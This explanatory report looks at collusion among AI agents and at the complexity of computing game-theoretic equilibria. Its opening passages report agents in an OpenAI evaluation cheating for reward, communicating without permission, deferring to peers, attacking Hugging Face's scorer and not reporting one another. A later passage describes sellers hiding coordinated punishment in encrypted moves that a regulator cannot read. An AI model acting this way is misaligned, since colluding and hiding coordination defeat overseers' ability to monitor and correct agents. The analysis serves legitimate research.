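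OpenAI lists four contributing patterns: cheating on tasks for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access or information that might help the group. METR found that some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments. The group was far from perfectly coordinated, though, and one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

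Both incidents count against relying on limited contact alone, because the agents communicated even though OpenAI had tried to prevent it. The setups also fell well short of Drexler's other conditions. The agents worked for long periods, could see what others had left behind, and had no reward for reporting another agent, and many were copies of the same model. Anderson knows of no evidence that any of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to report or stop the others.

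### Strategy, imitation or deference?

Agents might collude because they expect to gain by it, because they copy other agents, or because training has taught them to go along with what others ask. Changing the reward should stop an agent that colludes for gain, but it may do little to stop one that copies others or goes along out of habit.

There is good evidence that agents collude strategically. In the mutual-checking game, accepting unread work earned higher rewards, and agents said so in their notes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned explicitly about the scorer, and those with harder tasks and more room to reason were more likely to join in. But strategy alone doesn't explain why most of Cahyono's agents kept accepting work after learning that rewards had stopped, or why an agent would risk its own task for the group.

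Imitation could explain some of this. Anderson reports that one agent justified continuing the attack on Hugging Face with the words "peers doing it". But in Cahyono's experiment, a newcomer whose partner kept accepting unread work never did the same unless there was a reward for it. Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. So they may have used their peers' example as an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway.

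OpenAI itself believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training, in which models learn to work in teams using an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to share information, and OpenAI says training then reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. During the attack, agents also obeyed orders from their peers. When one asked the others to hold back while it prepared its next step, they discussed waiting for permission. Another recognised that it should not harm a real company and paused until a peer told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

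These explanations overlap, since an agent that earns reward by deferring to others in training will later defer even when it gains nothing. Anderson would worry less about the incident if training for teamwork largely explained it than if agents had learned to collude as a general strategy for getting reward. The UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across separate test runs, so the problem is not confined to one developer.

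A developer could run a direct comparison by training two otherwise identical models, one with teamwork tasks and one without, and then varying whether the models benefit from following a peer's request. The test conditions would also matter. OpenAI ran the July evaluations with reduced safeguards, and it later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the public ChatGPT's system prompt and software.

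## The difficulty of computing equilibria in one-shot games

Most of the games so far fit in a table with two rows and two columns, but about 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the Hugging Face incident. The table grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion (10¹⁰) joint outcomes. Each outcome gives every agent a payoff, so the full table holds 100 billion numbers. An eleventh agent would multiply the number of outcomes by ten.

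A game's size is only part of the difficulty. Many large games have short descriptions, for example because each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. A game whose whole payoff table fits in a small file can still be hard to solve.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. One version of the proof uses a rule that adjusts all players' probabilities at once. Each action's new probability is (old probability + gain) / (1 + total gains), where the gain is how much better the action would do than the player's current mixture, or 0 if it would do worse.

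In chicken, suppose both cars yield half the time. Yielding then earns 4 on average, going earns 3.5 and the mixture earns 3.75, so yielding has a gain of 0.25. The rule raises the probability of yielding from 0.5 to 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. At the mixed equilibrium, where both cars yield two-thirds of the time, neither action has a gain, so the rule leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that every game has such a resting point. He proved that any continuous rule that maps a solid region without holes into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem doesn't give that point's location, though, and players who keep applying Nash's rule may cycle forever.

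In a two-player game, a computer can always find an equilibrium by trying every pair of sets of actions that the two players might use. For each pair, a simple calculation finds probabilities that form an equilibrium or shows that there are none. With ten actions each, there are about a million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. With 50 actions each, the payoff table has only 2,500 cells, but there are about 10³⁰ pairs.

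### The end of the line

The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 to study problems like this, where a solution must exist but may be hard to find. Its defining problem, called end-of-the-line, involves a huge number of points, some of them joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. One short program gives the point after any given point, and another gives the point before it. You know one point that starts a line, and you have to find another point where a line starts or ends.

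The line from the known starting point must end somewhere. It cannot go on forever, because the number of points is finite, and it cannot run back into itself, because some point would then have two arrows coming in. But if every point has a label of 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the line at a billion steps a second could take 40 trillion years. A faster method would have to find some pattern in the two programs.

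PPAD contains every search problem that a computer can quickly translate into this puzzle, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation, which uses a 1964 algorithm by Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson. The algorithm moves between pairs of strategies that meet all the conditions for equilibrium except possibly one. These moves link the pairs into lines, and the ends of the lines are exactly the equilibria, apart from an artificial starting point. The algorithm often works well in practice, but in some games the line it follows is exponentially long.

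Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse, that a computer can quickly turn any end-of-the-line puzzle into a game whose equilibria give a solution. Their games work like electronic circuits. Each player's probability of choosing an action stands for a number, and the payoffs force one player's probability to equal, say, the sum of two others'. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that the result holds even for games with two players. Both papers appeared in full in 2009. Finding a Nash equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. A method is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

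With three players, the exact equilibrium probabilities can be irrational numbers, which nobody can write out in full. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) places the problem of computing an exact equilibrium in a different class, FIXP. It also lists other PPAD-complete problems, including computing equilibria of some markets and auctions.

### Is PPAD really hard?

Nobody has proved that PPAD is hard. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. An equilibrium is quick to check, so if P equaled NP, equilibria would be quick to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, described the P versus NP question as open on 3 December 2026.

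The main evidence for hardness comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of proofs that PPAD is hard if certain cryptographic problems are hard. The first, by Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen in 2015, relied on the strong assumption that it is possible to hide how a program works. A 2026 proof by Choudhuri assumes only that a well-studied problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard.

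AI recently disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. OpenAI announced the result in October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* why this does not refute PPAD-ETH, a similar hypothesis that researchers use for end-of-the-line. The new 3-SAT algorithms only divide the exponent by a slowly growing factor, and the usual statement of PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of that size.

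Papers from November 2026 still leave open the possibility of a fast algorithm for PPAD problems. For example, *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) classifies markets as easy or hard, but this classification holds only if no such algorithm exists.

### What approximation buys

Agents may not need an exact equilibrium. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The table shows how the difficulty of computing one depends on ε when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

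| Players | Allowed error ε | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | PPAD-complete |
| Two | Shrinks as the game grows, such as 1 divided by the number of actions | PPAD-complete |
| Two | Small and fixed | Between fast and exponential, if PPAD-ETH holds |
| Two | Just above 0.3095 | Fast |
| Three | Just above 0.5 | Fast |
| Enough players, depending on ε | Any fixed number below 1 | Not fast, if PPAD-ETH holds |

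An error of 1/2 is easy to achieve with two players:

1. Pick any action for A.
2. Let B play its best response to that action.
3. Find A's best response to B's action, and let A toss a coin between it and the action from step 1.

Each player is then playing a best response at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2. In the example of the two sellers, if the starting point is High, B charges Low and A tosses a coin between High and Low. A earns 2.5 on average but could earn 5.

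Better guarantees took much longer to find. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced the guaranteed error for two players from 1/3 to about 0.3095. This is still very loose. If we divide the sellers' payoffs by 15 to put them between 0 and 1, each seller can gain 5/15, or 1/3, by undercutting at High–High. Full collusion would therefore have counted as an approximate equilibrium under the old guarantee, and the new one only just excludes it.

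For a small fixed error ε, the best known method searches for equilibria in which each player randomises evenly over a short list of actions. With N actions, it takes roughly N to the power (log N)/ε² steps, according to *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026). With 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, that is about 1,000⁶⁹⁰ steps, so the method is impractical. The paper also shows that no method can be much faster if two conjectures hold, PPAD-ETH and PCP for PPAD. The second holds that circuit puzzles related to end-of-the-line stay hard even if a solution may break a small share of the rules. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the second conjecture, but still treats it as a hypothesis.

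Equilibria become harder to approximate as players are added. When the three-player method is extended one player at a time, the error it can guarantee rises to about 0.89 for ten players. Deng and colleagues prove that, under PPAD-ETH, for any fixed error below 1 there is a number of players at which no fast method can guarantee that error. This holds even if the method may ignore any fixed share of the players below 100%.

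Even approximate equilibria can be hard to compute in large networks where each agent has two actions and affects only a few others. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and every agent chooses by coin toss, none can gain more than 1/2 by switching, because a coin toss earns the average of the two actions' payoffs. Finding strategies that lower this limit by any fixed amount is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. Argyrios Deligkas and co-authors proved this with a circuit puzzle they introduced in *Pure-Circuit* (2022).

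### Correlated equilibrium by linear programming

Correlated equilibria are much easier to find. Finding one only requires solving a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers routinely solve linear programs with millions of variables.

In chicken, the variables are the probabilities with which the mediator picks each outcome. Let YY be the probability that both cars yield, YG that A yields and B goes, GY the reverse, and GG that both go. The program for the highest total payoff is:

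Maximise 12·YY + 9·YG + 9·GY + 0·GG, subject to

- 6·YY + 2·YG ≥ 7·YY + 0·YG (A obeys "yield")
- 7·GY + 0·GG ≥ 6·GY + 2·GG (A obeys "go")
- 6·YY + 2·GY ≥ 7·YY + 0·GY (B obeys "yield")
- 7·YG + 0·GG ≥ 6·YG + 2·GG (B obeys "go")
- YY + YG + GY + GG = 1, with no probability below 0.

The solution is YY = 1/2 and YG = GY = 1/4, for a total of 10.5. This is the same plan that earlier gave each car 5.25 on average.

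A Nash equilibrium also requires the cars to randomise independently. In this game that means YY × GG = YG × GY. The mixed equilibrium satisfies this condition, since 4/9 × 1/9 = 2/9 × 2/9, but the mediator's best plan does not, since 1/2 × 0 ≠ 1/4 × 1/4. This condition multiplies variables together, so the problem is no longer a linear program. That hardly matters in a 2-by-2 game, but in larger games it can turn an easy problem into a PPAD-complete one.

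Size is still a problem with linear programming. For the ten agents with ten actions each, the program has only 900 obedience conditions but ten billion variables. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found a way to compute a correlated equilibrium for many large games that have short descriptions, without writing out the table. Finding the best correlated equilibrium can still be hard. Agents that learn with low swap regret can also approach correlated equilibria without anyone solving a linear program.

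### Ruling out a bad equilibrium

A regulator may care more about whether any equilibrium is collusive than about finding an equilibrium. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that several questions of this kind are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. One such question is whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later extended this result to many other properties, such as a high total payoff or the use of a particular action, even when the two players are in identical positions.

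Fortnow's blog post illustrates NP-hardness with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed list is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find such a group much faster than trying every possibility. Similarly, a regulator can quickly check that no seller gains by deviating from a proposed collusive equilibrium, but to certify that a market has none, it may have to rule out an enormous number of candidates. The sellers have an easier task because they need to find only one collusive equilibrium.

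Linear programming partly solves the regulator's problem. It can find the highest total profit in any correlated equilibrium, which is also an upper limit for Nash equilibria because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. For the two sellers, this limit is 10, the total at Low–Low, so their one-round game has no collusive equilibrium of either kind.

However, the limit can be higher than the total in any Nash equilibrium. In chicken it is 10.5, while the best Nash equilibrium totals 9.33. If the cars were sellers and a regulator wanted to rule out totals of 10 or more, the test would be inconclusive. But this limit may be more relevant to AI sellers than the best Nash total, because a shared pricing program could supply the signal that a correlated equilibrium needs. These results apply to a single round, and collusion usually depends on repetition.

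### Teams, battlefields and stable equilibria

Several results from 2026 locate the border between easy and hard games more precisely.

In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium quickly. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) study zero-sum games between teams. For example, two agents might defend a network against two attackers, with each agent choosing without seeing its partner's choice. Finding a Nash equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete, so researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists. This holds even for an approximate equilibrium, if the allowed error is inversely proportional to some fixed power of the game's size. With several agents against one, the problem is complete for CLS, a class inside PPAD that researchers also believe to be hard.

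The team game is hard to solve because teammates must randomise separately. If each team could use a shared random signal to pick its joint plan, the game would again have two players and linear programming would solve it. It remains open whether the team game becomes easier to solve when a fixed error is allowed. Finding the equilibrium that is best for a team is NP-hard, even against a single opponent.

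In the Colonel Blotto game, each player divides a budget of soldiers among battlefields and earns a payoff on each. Companies face a similar choice when they split an advertising budget among regions. With 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, a player has about 4.3 trillion ways to divide them. Fast methods for computing an equilibrium still exist for the classic version, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

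*The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) shows that equilibria are no longer easy to compute when the players' payoffs need not sum to zero. Finding an approximate equilibrium is then PPAD-hard with just two players and two battlefields, even if sending more soldiers to a battlefield never lowers a player's payoff there and each battlefield has only four payoff levels. As in the team game, the allowed error shrinks as the game grows.

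The rule for settling ties can also determine whether an equilibrium is easy to compute. In a winner-takes-all version with several players, each player has its own value for every battlefield. If tied winners share the value equally, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only five players, but if every tied winner gets the full value, a fast algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The designer of a market for AI agents could therefore make its equilibria easier to compute by changing the rule for ties.

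Kontogiannis and colleagues study equilibria that could be stable. Except in borderline games, every equilibrium of a two-player game has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In chicken, the two equilibria in which neither player randomizes have index +1, and the mixed one has −1. Under a broad family of processes by which players adjust their strategies, an isolated equilibrium can be stable only if its index is +1, though an index of +1 doesn't guarantee stability.

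Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding an exact equilibrium of index +1 in a two-player game that is guaranteed not to be borderline is PPADS-complete. PPADS is defined by a stricter version of the end-of-the-line puzzle, in which the solution must be the end of a line and not the start of another one. PPADS contains PPAD and may be larger, so asking only for equilibria that could be stable doesn't make the search easier in general and may make it harder.

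### If no computer can find it, will agents reach it?

Some computer scientists conclude from such results that equilibrium is a poor prediction of behaviour. Kamal Jain's version of the argument is that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. For AI agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agents are programs, so a computer can simulate a group of them about as quickly as they run.
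2. If agents quickly reached equilibrium in every game, simulating them would be a fast method for finding equilibria.
3. No such method exists.
4. There are therefore games in which agents do not reach equilibrium quickly.
5. So equilibrium is a poor prediction of what agents will do.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and they would also apply to people if a computer could simulate people. The third is unproved but well supported. The fourth follows from the first three. The last step is the weak point, because the claim that "there are games" doesn't establish how common those games are.

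PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case. In games with random payoffs, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed in 2005 that a fast search usually finds an equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions. The cryptographic results give collections of PPAD problems that are hard on average, but these problems encode cryptographic puzzles, and nobody has shown that real markets resemble them. Many laboratory games are also tiny. Calvano's two sellers had 15 prices each, so a laptop can instantly solve their one-round game, which had 225 outcomes. Computational hardness also does not explain why Foster's language models missed the equilibrium of a 2-by-2 game.

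Even in a large game, an equilibrium can be easy to find if the game has the right structure. When two sellers offer similar products, a higher price from one often makes a higher price more profitable for the other. When it does, the sellers can reach an equilibrium by starting at the lowest price and repeatedly moving up to their lowest best response. If prices run from 0 to $100 in cents, this takes at most 20,000 rounds, because each round before they stop raises at least one price by at least a cent. Batziou and colleagues prove that games of this type have no fast general method if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, but their hard cases combine a huge number of separate choices with extremely fine scales, and a market with a few sellers has neither.

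Computing equilibria can also be manageable in networks where each agent affects only a few others. Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, gives faster methods for deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomizes. For agents in a chain, each with ten actions and affected only by its two neighbours, the main factor in the running time falls from 1,000 to 100. The method does not have to list the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint outcomes of a chain of 1,000 such agents.

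Equilibria are hard to compute in other realistic games. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* studies firms that choose how much to sell in several linked markets. A fast method can approximate an equilibrium if the number of firms per market is below a cutoff, which depends on the shape of demand. Above the cutoff, even approximating an equilibrium to within some fixed error is PPAD-hard, and this holds even when all the markets have the same demand and each firm sells in only a few. Anyone who relies on equilibrium predictions for a market with many linked sellers should therefore check whether the market is above such a cutoff.

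Approximate equilibria only partly solve the problem. An owner may not bother to fix an agent that earns 1% less than it could, so an equilibrium with errors that small would be a good enough prediction. But the hardness results for fixed errors suggest that agents may fail to reach even an approximate equilibrium in the worst games. The approximate equilibria that are always easy to compute allow such large errors that they predict hardly anything. High–High, for example, almost counts as one.

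The argument also applies to learning, because a learning rule is a program. Anagnostides and colleagues see their result as explaining earlier findings that some natural learning rules fail to converge in games between two teams of two. Some obstacles to learning are geometric rather than computational. Piliouras (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, considers points where no player can gain, to a first approximation, by a small change of strategy. In one simple zero-sum game, these points form a closed loop and one separate point. Piliouras proves that no smooth, deterministic process that leaves all these points unmoved can reliably draw players to them from every starting position. Such a process would have to shrink a region without holes steadily onto a set that contains a loop, which is impossible.

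Learning agents with low external regret can still approach coarse correlated equilibria, which are easier to reach than Nash equilibria. Pollatos and Kontogiannis cite fast low-regret methods for Colonel Blotto games with trillions of strategies. For a large game without special structure, coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore a safer prediction than Nash equilibrium, though it allows more outcomes.

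The difficulty of finding equilibria does little to protect buyers from collusion. The three sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study all settled on a price of 2.00, a round number that each could see the others charging, without searching through billions of strategies.

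## The difficulty of solving games that unfold over time

Those three sellers set prices repeatedly, and most AI agents also act more than once, often in a situation that their own actions change. A plan for such a game has to cover every situation the agent might encounter, so an agent with few actions can still have an enormous number of plans.

The standard model is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The game is in one of a finite number of states. In each round, every player chooses an action. The state and the actions determine the payoffs and the probability of each next state. In the fishery, for example, the state is the number of tons of fish in the lake. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

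In a partially observed stochastic game, each agent gets its own observation in every round instead of seeing the state itself. For example, a firm may see its own sales but not its rival's price. Each agent can base its next action on everything it has observed so far.

### Counting the plans

Suppose a delivery robot can move or wait at each step, after which its sensor reads "clear" or "blocked". A three-step plan needs one choice for the first step, two for the second (one for each reading) and four for the third (one for each pair of readings). That makes seven choices between two actions, so the robot has 2⁷ = 128 plans. Over five steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices and 2³¹ plans, or about two billion.

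With A actions and O possible observations, an agent has A^((Oʰ − 1)/(O − 1)) plans over h steps, a formula that *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) derives. The exponent grows exponentially with h. A robot with two actions and two possible observations has about 10³⁰⁸ plans over ten steps, and two such robots have more than 10¹⁸ pairs of plans over five steps.

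### Agents that share a goal

A problem with many possible plans is not necessarily hard, because a method might find the best plan without trying them all. But in 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no fast method exists in general, even for two agents with the same goal. Deciding whether the agents have a pair of plans that earns at least a given total is NEXP-complete when the number of rounds is smaller than the number of states.

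NEXP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time. It resembles NP, but the proofs can be exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that some NEXP problems have no fast method, whereas the hardness of PPAD depends on a conjecture. Most researchers believe that the hardest NEXP problems take more than exponential time.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square board with tiles, with rules about which tiles may be next to each other. In the game, each agent learns the position of one random square, but not the other agent's square, and must name the tile that belongs there. The agents lose if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that break the rules for neighbouring squares. Since neither knows which square the other has, they can be sure of not losing only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the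 entire board. On a board with a trillion squares, an agent can learn its position from 40 binary observations, so a short game can encode a very large puzzle.

| Who has to plan, over a limited number of rounds | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | In P | A fast method exists |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | A modest amount of memory is enough, but all known methods can take exponential time |
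| Two or more agents that share a goal and each see part of the state | NEXP-complete | Even checking a proposed plan can take exponential time |
| Two competing teams whose members each see part of the state | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle | The planner must also rule out every reply by the other team |

The jump from the second row to the third comes from the agents' separate information. If they could share every observation freely, one planner could treat them as a single agent. Garrido-Merchán sees this as the formal case for letting agents communicate. Some games are easier because the agents hardly interact. If each agent fully sees its own part of the world, no agent's actions affect another's part, and only the payoff connects them, the problem is only NP-complete.

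Designers often settle for less than the best plan. They can improve one agent's plan while keeping the other's fixed, then switch, and stop when changing either plan alone no longer helps. The result is a Nash equilibrium, but it may be a poor one, as when both players in the stag hunt go after hares.

### Agents with separate goals

Competition makes planning harder still. In *Competition adds complexity* (2007), Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether the first of two competing teams has plans that give each of its members a positive expected payoff whatever the second team does. A method for answering this has to find plans for the first team and then show that no reply by the second team defeats them.

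This problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, a class that contains NEXP and may be larger. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers any question of a given kind in one step. Here the questions are in NP, but they can be exponentially long because they describe every way the game could go once the first team's plans are fixed.

The question is stricter than asking for an equilibrium, because the first team's plans must work even against opponents willing to hurt themselves to defeat it. But agents that share a goal are a special case of agents that each have their own, so finding out whether agents with separate goals could all do well is at least as hard as finding out whether a team could.

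Short memories reduce the difficulty. If the delivery robot can react only to its latest sensor reading, it has just four plans, however long the game lasts. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that planning for agents with a shared goal is only NP-complete under this restriction. But the agents may miss much better plans that use what they saw earlier.

### Why a looser equilibrium no longer helps

A single agent that sees the state can plan quickly, but finding an equilibrium among several such agents is still hard, as it is in one-shot games. In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) study stationary strategies, which use the same probabilities whenever the game returns to a state. They prove that finding a Nash equilibrium in these strategies is in PPAD, a class of search problems that also contains the one-shot version. The problem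 remains PPAD-hard even if only one player acts in each state.

In a one-shot game, agents can avoid this difficulty by aiming for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program finds quickly. But in stochastic games, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium to within some fixed error is PPAD-hard, even with just two players who take turns. This result applies to equilibria that hold from every state. If they only have to hold on average over the starting states, the proof of hardness for a fixed error also relies on the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

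When players take turns, a stationary mediator has nothing to coordinate. Only one player acts in each state, and the mediator cannot link choices in different states because it draws a new recommendation every time. Every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game is therefore equivalent to a Nash equilibrium.

This left open whether the problem was hard only because the players took turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) showed that turn-taking was not the only cause. In the paper's games, one player alone controls how the state changes, while both players affect the payoffs. A mediator can coordinate the players in ways that no Nash equilibrium allows, but finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete.

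These games are hard to solve because the problem is circular. How an agent should act in a state depends on what will happen later, and the game may later return to that state, where a stationary strategy must prescribe the same behaviour. A solution therefore has to be consistent with itself, like the fixed points in Nash's existence proof.

Allowing strategies to change with time removes this circularity. A planner can solve the last round first, use the resulting payoffs to solve the round before, and continue back to the start, a method called backward induction. A game with no last round can be cut off once later payoffs hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.95, all rounds after the 92nd together carry less than 1% of the weight. The planner then has to solve one linear program per state in each round, or 9,200 for a game with 100 states. These programs are small if there are few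 players.

Agents can also learn such an equilibrium without knowing the rules of the game beforehand, using a method from Daskalakis and colleagues. The experience this method needs grows only in proportion to the number of agents, while earlier methods for strategies of this kind needed an amount that grew exponentially. But the agents need a shared source of random numbers, which competing companies might not have unless a platform provides one.

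Shared randomness also helps in the games that Farina and colleagues study. If the agents draw one random seed at the start and each follows a stationary plan that depends on it, low-regret learning efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. The seed links their choices across states, which a stationary mediator cannot do.

### Recommending a whole plan

A mediator could also give each agent its complete plan before the game begins, as a traffic coordinator might send self-driving cars their full routes before they leave. But an agent that knows its whole plan has more reasons to disobey. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, show that ordinary backward induction fails in this setting.

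Their example adds an exit to a game with the same payoffs as the choice of data format. Agent A can leave with 1.25 or join agent B, and joining gives A 2 if both use A's format and 1 if both use B's. If the mediator will choose the format by tossing a fair coin, A expects 1.5 from joining and should join. But if A sees from its plan that both will use B's format, it knows joining will give it only 1, so it leaves.

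The remedy is to use only correlated equilibria in which an agent expects the same payoff whatever it is told to do, so it can't learn from its plan how well it will do later. For example, always choosing A's format meets this condition, and A then joins. With this change, backward induction quickly finds an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players in a game with a limited number of rounds, though the running time grows exponentially with the number of players. For many players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the mediator has to draw its recommendations separately for each state.

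This method requires every agent to see the state, which rules out games with private information, such as poker. Game theorists call these extensive-form games and draw them as trees that show every possible sequence of moves and what each player knows at each point. In November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding an exact whole-plan equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players, if no player forgets anything. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive the proofs.

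The problem is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and may be easier. Cheval and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness only for a version that limits how many combinations of plans the mediator may choose from. Fast methods already exist for approximating an equilibrium to within any fixed error. An exact equilibrium is also quick to compute if the mediator reveals each recommendation only when the agent reaches the decision it applies to.

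Ruling out bad equilibria is much harder in games that unfold over time, where the linear programming that helps a regulator in one-shot games is not enough. In an extensive-form game with whole-plan recommendations, even deciding whether the players' total payoff can exceed a given amount is EXPTIME-hard, according to a 2026 result by Horn that Cheval and colleagues cite. This means no algorithm can solve every case of the problem in polynomial time.

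### Repeated games as a test case

Two-player repeated games are easier to solve than one-shot games because threats of retaliation make many outcomes stable. In 2005, Littman and Stone gave a fast algorithm for two players who care about their average payoff over the whole game. For each player, a linear program finds the lowest payoff that the other can force on it. This is 5 for each of the two sellers. The algorithm then looks for a schedule of actions that gives both players more than this, and enforces it with the threat of punishment.

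Repeated games with three players are harder to solve than those with two because two of the players may have to punish the third together. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that computing how severely they can punish the third player is NP-hard if they have to randomise independently. It also shows that finding even one approximate equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is PPAD-hard, whether or not the method computes this punishment.

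They prove it by adding a third player, the kibitzer, to an ordinary two-player game. With the two sellers, it works like this:

1. The sellers choose prices. At the same time, the kibitzer names one seller and an alternative price.
2. The named seller pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by switching to that price. If switching would have cost it money, the kibitzer pays instead. No other payments take place.
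3. If both sellers charge High, the kibitzer can name seller A and Low, and collect 15 − 10 = 5. If both charge Low, nothing it names can earn it money.
4. In general, the kibitzer can profit in a round unless the sellers are playing a Nash equilibrium of their original game, and it never has to lose.

Each player can guarantee itself an average of at least 0, and the payments always add up to 0, so each player averages exactly 0 in equilibrium. If the sellers ever stopped playing their one-shot equilibrium, the kibitzer could profit in that round and still avoid losses later. Solving the repeated three-player game therefore also solves the one-shot two-player game, which is PPAD-hard in general.

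Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but challenge its relevance. They argue that finding equilibria quickly matters largely because real players have limited computing power, so the players who might deviate are limited too. Borgs and colleagues allowed deviations that no computer could calculate in a reasonable time, and implicitly assumed that players could not remember their earlier calculations. Halpern and colleagues change both assumptions, add standard public-key encryption, and obtain a fast method for finding an approximate equilibrium.

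In this equilibrium, the players follow a fixed schedule of actions. If one deviates, the others use their next moves to exchange an encrypted random seed, which lets them coordinate a punishment that the deviator cannot predict. Shared randomness makes the punishment easy to compute. In the kibitzer's game, for example, two sellers with a hidden shared signal can keep the kibitzer from profiting by playing a coarse correlated equilibrium of their original game, which they can find by linear programming, whereas without a signal they need a Nash equilibrium.

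The players communicate only through their moves, so they need no separate channel. If the moves were prices, sellers could in principle use them to coordinate a secret punishment even while a regulator could see every price, though nobody has reported pricing agents doing this.

Hardness results are therefore a weaker basis for predicting the behaviour of agents that remember, randomise and cannot break each other's encryption. If sellers can easily find their one-shot equilibrium, as they can in the standard laboratory market, the threat of returning to it may be enough to sustain collusion without encryption.

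### What practitioners compute instead

People who train agents for large games rarely look for an exact solution. Many use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The agent's strategies can cycle, as best responses do in rock-paper-scissors. In two-player zero-sum games, with suitable methods, the average of all the versions approaches an equilibrium even when no single version does. Garrido-Merchán therefore considers it an error to report only the final version.

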